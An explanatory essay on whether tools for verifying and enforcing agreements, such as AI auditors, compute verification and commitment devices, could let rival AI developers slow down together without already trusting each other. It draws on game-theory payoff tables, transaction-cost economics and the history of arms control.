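# Whether coordination technology can be adopted without prior coordination

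## What coordination technology is and what the dispute is about

Coordination technology means tools that make it easier to find, monitor, enforce or commit to an agreement. Signed contracts and spy satellites both fit the definition, though most current writing concerns newer tools, many of which use artificial intelligence (AI) and exist only as designs. Interest in them has grown because of a problem that AI companies face. Two companies building advanced AI systems might each think the technology is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe, and each might be willing to slow down if the other did. Neither can see inside the other's data centres to check whether its rival has slowed down or only claims to have, so both carry on at full speed. A tool that let each company check the other might allow both to slow down. But both would have to let the tool in first, and people disagree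 about whether rivals who distrust each other that much would ever do so.

The example closely resembles a real case. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI development. The signers said that competition kept any company from slowing down alone, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They also wrote that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace deliberately, as quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

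Anthropic has since acted alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its head, Dario Amodei (2026), announced on 30 November that the AI company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model.) A few hours later, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), the leaders of its rival OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how far AI systems might surpass human intelligence. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original start date or would see the real one. It still held that something had changed, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Securities law had thus provided a little verification, more or less by accident.

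### The main kinds

Some of the tools help parties find a deal. Forethought, a research organisation that wants to see such tools built, describes automated negotiation in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*. Each side tells an AI delegate what it wants, the delegates negotiate through a neutral mediating system, and each delegate returns with a proposal. The mediator can take account of facts that neither side would tell the other, such as the lowest price a seller would accept. Forethought concedes that, because of impossibility theorems, the system can't always make honesty the best strategy for each side unless the parties give up many good deals.

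Arbitration tools settle disputes over deals the parties have already made. Two firms might agree in their contract to send any dispute to an AI adjudicator, which would collect the records, issue a ruling and release money from escrow (money a third party holds until both sides have met the terms). A cheap ruling could make a contract worth signing when a lawsuit would cost more than the contract is worth.

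Confidential monitoring is meant to let a company prove something about its conduct without showing its files to a competitor. In Forethought's design, companies A and B jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions in advance. The auditor examines A's data and reports to both companies on those questions, including how much it trusts the access it was given. The operator then deletes A's data. Forethought considers this one of the harder tools to build because the useful versions need very high reliability.

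Verification means judging from evidence whether a party is keeping to an agreed rule. For AI, the rule might limit the training of new models, which takes enormous amounts of computation on specialised chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes one method. Network taps record traffic to and from the developer's servers, and a separate auditing environment reruns work, compares the answers and discloses limited information. The design controls the movement of information so closely that neither side has to trust the other's chips.

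Commitment devices make a promise hard to break. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) divides them into "soft" devices, which penalize breaking the promise, and "hard" devices, which remove the option, as when an invading general burns his boats. A contract with a penalty clause is a soft device, and it takes effect only when all its parties consent. A party can also bind itself alone, most easily by doing something it can't undo. It is usually much harder for a party to bind itself alone to a conditional promise, such as "I will stop if you stop", which is the kind rivals most often need.

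All of these tools work for bad agreements too. Forethought warns that they could serve price-fixers or people plotting a coup.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple models that fit the two developers. In both, each developer either races or restrains itself, meaning it slows down until safety work catches up. Each chooses without knowing the other's choice. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second, and larger numbers are better.

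| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B restrains and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both race and get 1 each, although joint restraint would give them 3 each. Dafoe and colleagues point out that more communication can't solve the problem, because neither player lacks any information. A promise to restrain is worth little when the promiser gains by breaking it. The problem can be solved by a conditional commitment, in which one player binds itself to restrain if and only if the other does. The other player then gets 3 by restraining and 1 by racing.

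The game changes if a lone racer gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because it shares the danger from its own unsafe system. Against a restrained rival, restraint now pays 3 and racing pays 2. Against a racing rival, racing still pays more, 1 rather than 0. Each developer does best by matching the other, and both prefer mutual restraint to a race. This is the assurance game, or Stag Hunt. The obstacle is doubt about what the other developer will do. If A thinks B will restrain with probability *p*, restraint earns A 3*p* on average and racing earns 1 + *p*, so A should restrain only if *p* is above one half. Talk can help in this game, since a player who announces restraint and is believed does best by following through.

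The companies' public statements don't show whether they are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. An honest player of the assurance game would say "We would slow down if they did," but a player of the prisoner's dilemma also gains by saying it, because a rival who believes it may slow down.

A monitoring tool can turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Suppose both developers have one, and it exposes a secret racer with probability *q*, early enough for the other developer to start racing too. The racer then gets 1 with probability *q* and 4 otherwise, an average of 4 − 3*q*. On these numbers, secret racing is worse than joint restraint, which gives 3, once *q* is above one third. Each developer still needs confidence that the other will restrain, because a developer that expects its rival to race does better by racing (1 against *q*). A race that has already started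 can therefore continue. With this tool, A should restrain if *p*, the probability that its rival restrains, is above (1 − *q*)/(2*q*), which is one half when *q* is one half and one quarter when *q* is two thirds.

The calculation leaves out false alarms, which could set two honest developers racing. It also assumes that both developers already have the tool and believe it. Dafoe and colleagues observe that moving to cooperation is often harder than sustaining it, because the parties have not yet seen the new arrangement hold.

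### Five stages of adoption

Much of the argument runs together several things under the word "adoption". It helps to separate five stages.

| Stage | What it involves | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing | Finding a method that could work | One party |
| Building | Making a device or program that does work | One party |
| Installing | Putting it where it can gather the evidence | One party on its own premises; on a rival's, only with the rival's consent |
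| Agreeing | Settling the rules that the tool will check | Two parties at least |
| Relying | Acting on the results, for instance by staying slow because the rival has | Each party decides alone, but usually needs the other's help to have grounds for trust |

A group can invent and build coordination technology without anyone else's permission. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) emphasizes that one group can often speed up a helpful application by itself, whereas delaying a dangerous one may take consensus. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argues that building such technology also makes later agreement easier by reducing the costs and security worries that stand in the way. But a group that could fund the work may not do so. Forethought expects commercial incentives to fall short for confidential monitoring, which may need large sums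 up front while the benefits spread widely.

Installing network taps to monitor a rival requires the rival's cooperation, because the taps go on the inspected developer's servers. A developer can install taps on its own servers without asking anyone, but the evidence they produce is useful to its rivals and gives the developer no information about them. Satellites don't require the rival's cooperation, because the watcher owns all the equipment.

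An agreement to slow AI development has to cover more than the decision to slow down. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν από τις ΗΠΑ συντονισμό για τον ρυθμό ανάπτυξης της AI* (2026), a Greek report on the July statement, lists what the parties would have to settle: which development triggers the slowdown, who certifies compliance and when the limits end. It is also not obvious who the parties should be. OpenAI argued in June 2026 that democratic governments must set the rules, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines and a signer of the July statement, would rather the companies designed the mechanisms voluntarily before Washington steps in, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Rivals do sometimes negotiate terms. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic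 were reportedly negotiating a pact to stress-test each other's systems without keeping each other's data, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI And Anthropic Negotiate Deal To Stress Test Each Other's AI Systems*. The reported terms covered models already on sale, which a competitor can examine anyway, but not training.

Building the technology alone is less convenient than it seems, because others must also be willing to rely on it. A developer has little reason to trust a box that its competitor designed, because the competitor could have rigged it. Designers can make the box require less trust, as the network-tap scheme aims to do, or they can do the research jointly from the start. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) weighs several fields of research against the risks of working with a rival and finds verification among the most suitable.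 But joint research is itself a modest form of cooperation.

### Risks that come from competition

Better engineering reduces accidents with AI, and policing deters criminals who misuse it, but competition between developers can produce a bad result even when nobody makes a mistake or intends harm. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, from the policy institute IAPS, gives an example. Many current AI models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can read for signs of trouble. A design without readable reasoning might perform as well at lower cost. Everyone might be better off if all developers kept the readable kind, yet each may drop it for fear that the others will. Persuading one developer to be more careful would not change these incentives. IAPS calls the cost of keeping the readable design the "monitorability tax", and the size of that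 tax determines how strong a coordination mechanism the developers need.

A national law could change the payoffs for every company in one country. Fortune (2026) reported that AI companies want something like this, with neutral, government-backed checks and rules that apply to everyone at the same time. But American companies and officials also fear losing ground to China, as Axios noted, so the two governments face similar payoffs. Coordination technology is meant for cases like this, where there is no authority above the players.

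### The three positions

Supporters of the technology, including Forethought, hold that many agreements fail only because they are too hard to find and check, so better tools would help rivals agree to terms they refuse today. Critics reply that rivals must already trust each other and act together before they can install the tools or believe the results. On this view, the parties face a second-order problem of getting each other to create and pay for the tools that would solve their original one. Others think adoption can begin with one or a few parties who benefit from installing a tool or binding themselves even if no one else does, and that each such step makes the next party more likely to join.

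## The view that better tools make agreements possible

Supporters of coordination technology start from the fact that making and enforcing agreements takes money and effort. The parties have to find each other, settle the terms, write them down, check that everyone keeps to them and do something about anyone who doesn't. Economists call what the parties spend on this "transaction costs". A deal makes sense only if the parties' joint gain is larger than its transaction costs, so some deals that would otherwise leave everyone better off never happen.

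Suppose two drug companies are about to run the same safety tests and could together save $100,000 by sharing results. Neither wants the other to use its results for anything else, and preventing that takes auditors and lawyers. Then a monitoring program becomes available that does most of the auditors' work.

| | Without the program | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a partner | $10,000 | $10,000 |
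| Negotiating and writing the terms | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Monitoring | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Enforcing | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| **Total cost** | $120,000 | $80,000 |
| **Saving of $100,000, less costs** | −$20,000 | +$20,000 |

Without the program, the companies would lose $20,000 by cooperating, so they sensibly don't. With it, they gain $20,000, which they can split, even though neither has become more trusting or generous. Supporters think many failures to cooperate, including some very dangerous ones, resemble the case in the left-hand column.

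The example assumes the program already exists. If somebody has to spend $300,000 developing it, and each deal it makes possible is worth $20,000, the program pays for itself only after fifteen deals. Two companies with a single deal in mind wouldn't build it. The argument is strongest where one tool can serve many agreements, or where somebody with a wider interest, such as a government or a charity, pays for the development.

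### Coase and Keohane

The argument comes from the economist Ronald Coase. In 1937 he described transaction costs as "the cost of using the price system", according to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Ronald Coase* (2023). These included the work of finding out prices and negotiating a separate contract for every transaction. They helped him explain why firms exist, since hiring a clerk on one long contract is cheaper than bargaining over every letter the clerk types.

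Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, applied the idea to people who harm their neighbours, such as a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land and trample the crops. Suppose a fence would cost less than the crops are worth. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, he will build the fence to avoid paying. If the law lets the cattle roam, the farmer will pay for the fence. The law determines who pays, but the fence gets built either way, provided that the two can bargain at little cost. Friedman, in *The Swedes Get It Right*, concludes that the real problem is transaction costs, not the costs people impose on others.

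Coase believed that bargaining always has transaction costs. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, Coase (1991) held that a large part of economic activity exists to accomplish what high transaction costs would otherwise prevent. If he is right, two AI developers who endanger each other by racing might be doing so because the transaction costs of an agreement are still too high.

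Unlike the farmer and the rancher, governments make agreements without a court that will enforce them. *The demand for international regimes* (Keohane, 1982) uses transaction costs to explain how. International regimes are the standing rules and procedures that states set up for an area such as trade. The paper argues that states create them out of self-interest, partly because regimes supply information and make further agreements easier to reach. Once governments have general rules about tariffs, they don't have to invent a new system each time two of them want to lower one. The more closely issues are linked, the more states want regimes, which is roughly the point about the fifteen deals.

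Keohane also argued that a regime which supplies good information creates demand for its own survival, so it can outlast the conditions in which states set it up, such as the dominance of one powerful state. This helps the optimists, since it suggests that governments would find a verification system hard to give up once they depended on it. It gives them less support on how such a system would be created. Keohane's theory explains why states want regimes, but creating one may still take a dominant state willing to provide it, and no state now dominates both American and Chinese AI developers.

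### AI agents and the cost of bargaining

Since 2025, several writers have argued that AI is about to cut transaction costs very quickly. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out that these costs come from learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and monitoring compliance, and that AI agents (programs that act on a person's behalf) may come to do all of this at very little cost. People hurry to finish a negotiation because their time is valuable, but an agent is limited mainly by computing power, so it could start negotiating a summer rental eighteen months ahead and talk to dozens of landlords at once. Agents might also make it practical to use some methods that economists have admired for decades. The deferred acceptance algorithm, for example, produces stable matches between groups such as workers and employers, but it needs everyone to rank a long list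 of options, which few people will bother to do. An agent that had learned its owner's tastes could do the ranking.

Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, describes a more ambitious possibility in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. A family whose child has asthma would have an agent that sets a price on diesel fumes in its street. A delivery truck's agent would either pay that price or choose another route. Today, nobody would draft a contract over a few pence of pollution, so cities use bans or do nothing. Krier thinks a negotiation that now costs $10,000 in legal fees might cost pennies, and that the agents of 10,000 residents could form a bargaining group almost instantly when a factory wanted to pollute more.

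The British government's research funding agency ARIA has put nearly £50 million behind a programme built on the same premise. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) adds that the technology would make some new kinds of contract possible, as well as making contracts cheaper. A person applying for a loan could show a lender his financial history under a contract that makes the lender delete it after the decision and gives him cryptographic proof of the deletion, which he currently has no way to verify. ARIA admits that the cryptography is still impractical for many uses, and that secure hardware, which can already do similar things, gives weaker guarantees.

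Most of this is forecast, and the forecasters themselves give some reasons to doubt it. Shahidi and colleagues recall that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, which largely did not happen. They also warn that agents can make things worse even when it makes sense for each person to use one. If AI lets everybody send a tailored job application to every employer, employers receive too many applications and find it harder to choose anyone. Easier communication causes that failure, so coordination must require more than low transaction costs.

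Enforcement is a bigger difficulty. Krier accepts that his system depends on a state: if the truck's owner refuses to pay the fee, a court has to make him. He also accepts the economist Daron Acemoglu's point that rulers can't credibly promise not to abuse their power, because nobody above them can enforce the promise. Krier hopes that transparency would make cheating more politically damaging. He expects people to use the system first for office thermostats and parking disputes, and perhaps one day for disputes between states. The argument that easier bargaining makes agreements possible is fairly strong for two companies under the same government, at least where the law allows them to make the deal. For rival governments, it leaves out enforcement, which is the hardest part to supply.

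### Why build the tools early

In a March 2025 Forethought paper, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt apply the transaction-cost argument to the risks from AI itself. They write that decision-makers would sometimes all be happy with an agreement if they could trust one another to follow it. AI could help by improving monitoring, or by serving as an arms inspector that both sides could trust not to leak what it saw. It could also search for deals that human negotiators miss because they have too little time, too many parties to deal with, or secrets they can't reveal.

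Proponents of this view advise speeding up tools like these instead of waiting for the market to produce them. A group that wants better negotiation software can collect training data, write a test of how well such software performs, or design an interface that people will put up with. It can do any of this without a rival's permission, whereas a single holdout can spoil an attempt to delay a dangerous capability.

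Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt say that in some cases a technology might arrive only weeks or months earlier, and they don't claim to be able to bring one forward by decades. But they argue that AI is changing so fast that a few months could decide whether a protective tool arrives before the danger it protects against. They suggest that perhaps 30 per cent of people working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) should already be concentrating on such applications.

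The contrast between speeding up and slowing down seems right, and it means that the optimists can begin work without first solving the problem the work is meant to solve. But it applies only to inventing and building the tools, because a data centre's owner still has to let a finished inspector in. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt list ways to ease adoption, such as building a trusted brand and preparing important institutions to use the tools quickly, but these rely on persuasion, and an institution can refuse. They also worry that commitment devices could set off a race to extort opponents with credible threats.

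Early work on a tool may also influence negotiations before anyone installs it. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a proposal for checking AI agreements between rival powers, argues that the rules the United States and China negotiate will depend largely on whether anyone can verify them. Diplomats rarely spend years on a rule they cannot check. A working prototype could therefore widen the range of treaties they consider, even if neither government had yet agreed to use it.

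### The AI auditor

The confidential monitor, an AI auditor that Forethought sketched in 2026, is the most developed tool the optimists have proposed for rivals. Suppose company A has promised not to train a model above a certain size, and company B wants to know whether A is keeping the promise. B would have little reason to believe an auditor that A had picked alone, so the two companies hire one together.

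The auditor then gets access to all of A's data. It can ask for material that seems important and missing, so A can't just hand over records it has selected. The auditor forms competing explanations of what A has been doing and checks which ones the records support. Here it might compare the training logs with the electricity bills and the engineers' schedules.

The auditor reports its answers and whether anyone tried to distort its findings. The operator then deletes A's data, so B learns whether A kept to the limit but not how A trains its models. For a mutual slowdown, the companies would repeat the process with the roles reversed.

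In this basic version, A must trust the operator to delete the data, and B must trust that the auditor is competent and that A hasn't bribed or hacked it. Forethought describes more ambitious versions that would require less trust, using hardware that proves it is running the agreed program and can't keep or leak anything. Forethought also suggests that robot inspectors might one day visit A's offices and interview employees.

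Forethought has several doubts about this view, including that the useful versions of these tools may need very high reliability. Its guesses about early uses, which it labels low-confidence, are modest. An auditor might confirm that the documents one side withheld in a lawsuit are protected by legal privilege, or that a supplier's goods are ethically sourced. Forethought also recommends building a system that tries to tell whether its environment is real or counterfeit. The problem is hard because a company that wanted to cheat could show the auditor convincing false records, or an imitation of its whole computer network. Forethought expects diplomacy to adopt coordination tools more slowly than business does, although the stakes in diplomacy may be much higher.

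Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more confident that a limited version is ready. He compares software with human inspectors of nuclear weapons. Unlike an inspector, who can't help remembering what he sees, a program can be written to keep only the answer, and both sides can read its code before it runs. The British government's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have demonstrated a procedure of this kind, in which the parties inspected the code and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. Harack thinks companies and regulators could use the approach at scale today.

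Harack would not trust the demonstrated system with state secrets. It depended on a family of technologies that includes confidential computing, a feature of some chips that shields data while a program works on it. The industry designed this feature for ordinary commercial customers, and Harack thinks it might be foolhardy to rely on it against a determined attack by the United States or China. A system fit for great powers would need a few more years of research, engineering and policymaking. The demonstration is good evidence that organisations can check something privately when they want to, but weaker evidence about rivals, because nobody involved was trying to cheat.

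### What detection does to the payoffs

Even a perfect auditor would only produce information, and the optimists need that information to change what rivals do. The prisoner's dilemma between the two AI developers shows how it could. With a monitor that catches a secret racer with probability *q*, early enough that both end up racing and get 1 each, the average payoffs become:

| | B restrains | B races |
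|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | *q*, 4 − 3*q* |
| **A races** | 4 − 3*q*, *q* | 1, 1 |

The most attractive result in the optimists' case is that a monitor can sustain an agreement even if it misses most cheating. Once the probability of detection, *q*, reaches one third, a party gains no more by cheating than by restraint.

The one-third figure depends on the payoffs. The required probability of catching a cheat is what a successful cheat gains over honest restraint, divided by what the cheat loses if caught. Here that is 1 divided by 3. If winning the race in secret were worth 10 instead of 4, it would be 7 divided by 9, or about 78 per cent. A race for a decisive lead over everybody else, the case that worries people most, therefore needs a far better monitor than ordinary commercial competition does.

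The monitor's speed also matters, because a cheat who is caught late may keep some of its head start. If the cheat ends up with 2 instead of 1, the monitor has to catch half of all cheating to deter it. If the cheat ends up with more than 3, even a perfectly reliable monitor will not deter it.

False alarms also raise the threshold. Let *f* be the probability that the monitor wrongly accuses an honest developer and sets both developers racing. Honest restraint is then worth 3 − 2*f*, and *q* must be at least (1 + 2*f*)/3. If the chance of a false alarm is 10 per cent, *q* must be at least 40 per cent.

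Supporters can answer that parties would check more than once. If a single check has a 10 per cent chance of catching a cheat, four independent checks have a 34 per cent chance of catching it at least once, which is just enough in the original game. When the prize is worth 10, fifteen checks are needed. These figures depend on the checks being independent, but a trick that fools an auditor once will probably fool it every month, so satellites and whistleblowers might add more than extra visits from the same program.

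If B is already racing, however, A does slightly better by racing too, even with a monitor that catches 90 per cent of cheating. A gets 1 for racing against 0.9 for stopping, and B faces the same numbers. Mutual racing therefore remains an equilibrium for every *q* below 1, meaning that neither side gains by changing course alone. When *q* is exactly 1, A does equally well either way, so it still has no positive reason to stop.

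So verification makes restraint stable once both developers have adopted it, but it doesn't lead them to adopt it. The optimists need another reason to think the developers will move from one equilibrium to the other.

Supporters of this view have a decent argument. Good detection lowers the confidence that a developer needs in its rival's restraint before trying restraint itself. That threshold, (1 − *q*)/(2*q*), falls to about 6 per cent when *q* is 90 per cent, so even a very suspicious developer could reasonably try. But the result depends heavily on the payoff to a developer whose rival cheats undetected. If that payoff is −20 instead of 0, as it might be for a government that feared permanent defeat, the same monitor requires about 55 per cent confidence. Rivals with the most to lose from being fooled would therefore be the slowest to use the tool.

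Tools that help parties talk and bargain may also help them reach agreements once they can detect cheating. Good detection turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, where a promise is worth keeping if the other side believes it, so an announcement can lead both sides to hold back. Krier compares AI agents to a coordination device that lets everybody act on the same signals and contracts. A shared signal could simply be a date on which both developers pause. Without monitoring, the date wouldn't work, because each developer would still prefer to race when it arrived.

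A contract could go further by binding both developers to restraint only if both sign. If B refuses, A loses nothing by signing, because the contract never takes effect and both keep racing and get 1. If B signs, A gets 3 by signing and 1 by refusing. Signing is never worse for A, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do. A court might enforce such a contract between two American companies, if competition law permitted it. The American and Chinese governments have no court above them, so they would have to rely on detecting violations and threatening to start racing again.

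## The view that the tools need the cooperation they promise

Critics can accept that a good monitor makes secret racing unattractive, but object that rivals have to cooperate before they have one. Somebody must pay to develop it. Both developers must install it before either has any evidence about the other. If the developers are in rival countries, both governments must also want the agreement that the monitor would check. On this view, only rivals who have already solved most of their problem can get the tool.

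These are separate obstacles, and a tool that avoids one of them may run into another.

### Who pays

Scholars have tended to explain institutions by their benefits, arguing that people want rules and someone to enforce them because they are better off that way. Keohane's account of why governments want regimes is one example. The political scientist Robert Bates (1988), in *Contra Contractarianism*, asked why anyone supplies institutions. Suppose a village's wells are drying up and every household would gain from a warden who limited pumping. The warden saves water for all households, whether or not they pay his wages, so each would rather the others paid. If they all wait for others to pay, there is no warden. Bates thought this second-order problem was no easier than the original one. Elinor Ostrom quotes him in *Governing the commons* (1990) as saying that the new institution is "subject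 to the very incentive problems it is supposed to resolve".

Punishing shirkers doesn't solve this problem. Jon Elster, whom Ostrom also quotes, asked why a selfish worker would shun a colleague who refused to join the union. Shunning people is unpleasant, and the benefit goes to every member whether or not he takes part. The union could reward the shunners, but then somebody has to pay for the rewards. As Ostrom described the puzzle, nobody has reason to propose a rule unless people can commit to it, they can't credibly commit unless someone checks on them, and checking is work done mostly for other people's benefit.

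The example of the two AI developers shows when this matters. Each gets 1 if they race and 3 if both show restraint. Suppose they would both show restraint if a certain monitor existed, that developing it costs a total of 3, and that both can use it no matter who paid.

| | B pays | B doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays** | 1.5, 1.5 | 0, 3 |
| **A doesn't pay** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, because each developer does better by not paying, whatever the other does, although both would gain by splitting the bill. If the monitor costs only 1, it is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that pays for it alone ends up with 2, which is better than racing, so each would build it if sure that the other wouldn't. They may waste time waiting for each other, but one of them has reason to give in and pay. On these payoffs, free-riding is most damaging when a tool costs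 between 2 and 4. Below 2, one developer has enough reason to pay alone, and above 4 the tool isn't worth its cost.

Keeping an institution running raises the same difficulty. Perc (2012), in *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*, simulated a game in which some players contributed to a common project, some contributed and also paid into a fund for fining people, and some contributed nothing. Players tended to copy neighbours who were doing better. The fund survived only when the players who contributed but wouldn't pay for enforcement had died out, though it could survive with up to half the players contributing nothing. The payment had to be smaller than the fine for refusing. With a payment of 1, and a fine for refusing set at half the full fine, the payers died out when the full fine was 1.99 and the refusers died out when it was 2.01.

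The simulation assumes that the fund can fine people who won't pay for it. A national regulator could fine AI companies, but nobody can fine the United States or China.

People do found institutions, so the argument must leave something out. Ostrom noted two accepted explanations. An entrepreneur may organize everybody by contract and keep the profit, or a ruler may organize them by force and keep part of the gains. Bates (2014), in *The New Institutionalism*, came to see founding an institution as an investment. A company that sold monitoring to both developers would have the same motive as the entrepreneur.

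Bates's earlier answer is less encouraging to supporters of the tools. He drew on game theorists who had shown that when two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma, a little uncertainty about each other's payoffs can make it worth cooperating for a while, in the hope that the other will reciprocate. He concluded that groups supply their own rules by building trust and a sense of community. On this account the trust has to come first, which is close to what critics of coordination technology believe.

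Ostrom was more hopeful. She studied people who shared fishing grounds and irrigation systems, some of whom had written and enforced their own rules without a ruler. She thought scholars had been too quick to treat every such case as a prisoner's dilemma. *Public Economies and the Endogenous Choice of Institutions* (Zambrano and Holder, 2018) quotes her later view that people caught in a dilemma will probably invest in changing it. But she also observed that shared norms make monitoring easier, and that villagers who hope their grandchildren will fish the same waters care more about the future than trawler owners who can move on. Companies competing for a lead of a few months seem more like the trawler owners.

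Zambrano and Holder also stress her point that people change their rules by using deeper rules about who may change them. American companies can rely on American law for those deeper rules, but the American and Chinese governments have much less to rely on.

### Why nobody installs first

Some tools work only if both sides install them. Suppose two developers can each put network taps on their own servers, at a cost of *c*, so that the other can check their conduct. If both install the taps, each can safely restrain itself and get a payoff of 3 − *c*. If only one does, it pays *c* and is still in a race.

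| | B installs | B doesn't install |
|---|---|---|
| **A installs** | 3 − *c*, 3 − *c* | 1 − *c*, 1 |
| **A doesn't install** | 1, 1 − *c* | 1, 1 |

Neither developer gains by letting the other install taps alone, because one set of taps doesn't end the race, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is below 2, each does best by matching the other, which makes it an assurance game. If *c* is above 2, the taps are a greater burden than the restraint is worth, and both are right to refuse them.

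If A thinks B will install with probability *p*, A should install when *p* is above *c*/2, where *c* is the cost of installing. At a cost of 1.5, A has to be more than 75 per cent sure that B will install, but at a cost of 0.2 it needs to be only a little over 10 per cent sure. Engineers can therefore help a good deal by making the tools cheaper. They can also help by making the tools reveal less, since the cost to a developer includes any secrets its rival might learn.

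The calculation favors the tools by assuming that if both developers install them, both will show restraint, which a monitor alone can't guarantee. Suppose installation leads to joint restraint only half the time and the race continues otherwise. If both install, the result is then worth 2 on average instead of 3, before costs, so *c* has to be below 1 and A has to be twice as sure as before that B will install.

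Bates pointed out that people in an assurance game may also disagree about which institution to set up. Suppose one monitoring design would give developer A a payoff of 4 and developer B a payoff of 2, while another would reverse them. Either is better than racing, but each developer may hold out for its favourite. Something like this happened in 1963, as Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative*, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban needed inspections, which could also be used for spying. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three a year, and Washington wanted seven. The two sides disagreed about other things too, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

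When an institution needs many members, the difficulty of going first becomes one of reaching critical mass. *Uncertainty, bias and the institution bootstrapping problem* (Anagnou, Salge and Lewis, 2025) models a group that shares a common resource. Defectors use the resource without contributing. Contributors each put 1 into a common pool. Monitors also contribute, and they punish defectors in return for a fifth of the pool. Everyone shares the rest. Over time, people copy whoever is doing better.

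With the paper's numbers, a group of 20 and five checks by each monitor, a defector's expected punishment is a quarter of the number of monitors. One monitor therefore creates an expected loss of 0.25, too little to make anyone pay 1. Contributing becomes the better choice only when there are more than four monitors. The first person to join pays 1 into the pool and 0.5 for his checks, and gets back 0.24. So an institution that starts with no members goes back to having none, even though it would hold together if enough people joined at once.

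The model is better evidence about this threshold than about the value of institutions. In the published payoffs, members get back only what they put in, minus the cost of monitoring, so a fully working institution leaves them slightly worse off than they would be without one. The institution is worthwhile only if it brings a benefit that the payoffs leave out, such as the recovery of a fishery.

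Anagnou and colleagues then asked what happens if people misjudge the risk of punishment. Fewer founders were needed when everyone overestimated it by half, and more were needed when everyone underestimated it by a quarter. Overestimating small risks and underestimating large ones also helped, though experiments have given mixed results on whether people do this, and it seems to depend on the task.

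Their most surprising result is that simple disagreement about the risk helped. They gave each person a different estimate, as likely to be too high as too low, ranging from a quarter of the true risk to four times it. This made the institution easier to start, and a wider range helped more. They call the errors unbiased, but estimates of a quarter of the true risk and four times it average more than twice the true risk, so the group probably still overestimated the risk. When they added or subtracted a random amount instead, the group could jump into cooperation, but the same noise could also make the institution collapse.

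Anagnou and colleagues accept that proportional errors don't fully solve the problem, because the group still needs a push, such as a strong leader or an influx of cooperators. Misjudgment also seems an awkward foundation for verification, which is supposed to make beliefs more accurate. A government might start cooperating because it overrated its rival's inspectors, but its intelligence officers would try to find out what the inspectors could really see.

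### Rivals who don't want a deal

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of cards* (1992) that the hostility that makes countries need limits on weapons also stops them from agreeing to any. Once they are friendly enough to agree, the limits no longer matter much. He called this the "arms control paradox" and concluded that arms control "is either impossible or unimportant" (quoted in Payne, *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control*, 2020). By this reasoning, coordination tools would achieve little even if they were free and both sides could install them on the same day.

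Gray based this on the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and the American and Soviet nuclear talks that began in 1969. He thought the success of such talks reflected how well the countries were getting on and did little to change it. Payne notes that Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, reached a similar conclusion about the Soviet talks.

Suppose a government expects to win the race and values racing at 5 but joint restraint at only 3. Even a perfect monitor that cost nothing would not persuade it to stop, because it is not racing out of fear that others would cheat.

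Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, applies the paradox to China and Russia. He observes that the United States wants arms control agreements with its adversaries, and neither wants nor needs them with Britain or France. He thinks no agreement can reconcile the adversaries' aims with American ones, because Washington wants stability that preserves the present world order and Moscow and Beijing want to replace it. He therefore expects meaningful arms control to fail however skilful the diplomats are. An August bulletin from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) likewise attributes rivals' weapons to their hostile political goals. Trachtenberg is the institute's vice president and Payne is a co-founder, so the three sources represent one school of thought more than three independent judgments.

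Weisiger (2024) reaches part of the same conclusion by a different route. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal before it makes sense to ask how they would verify one. Weisiger thinks today's leaders are not frightened enough, because nothing since the Cuban Missile Crisis has shown them so plainly how dangerous failing to agree could be. If a government seems eager for limits, its rival may also demand concessions on other issues, such as Ukraine. Offering a verification tool may therefore fail to get talks started, since the rival may take the offer as a sign of weakness.

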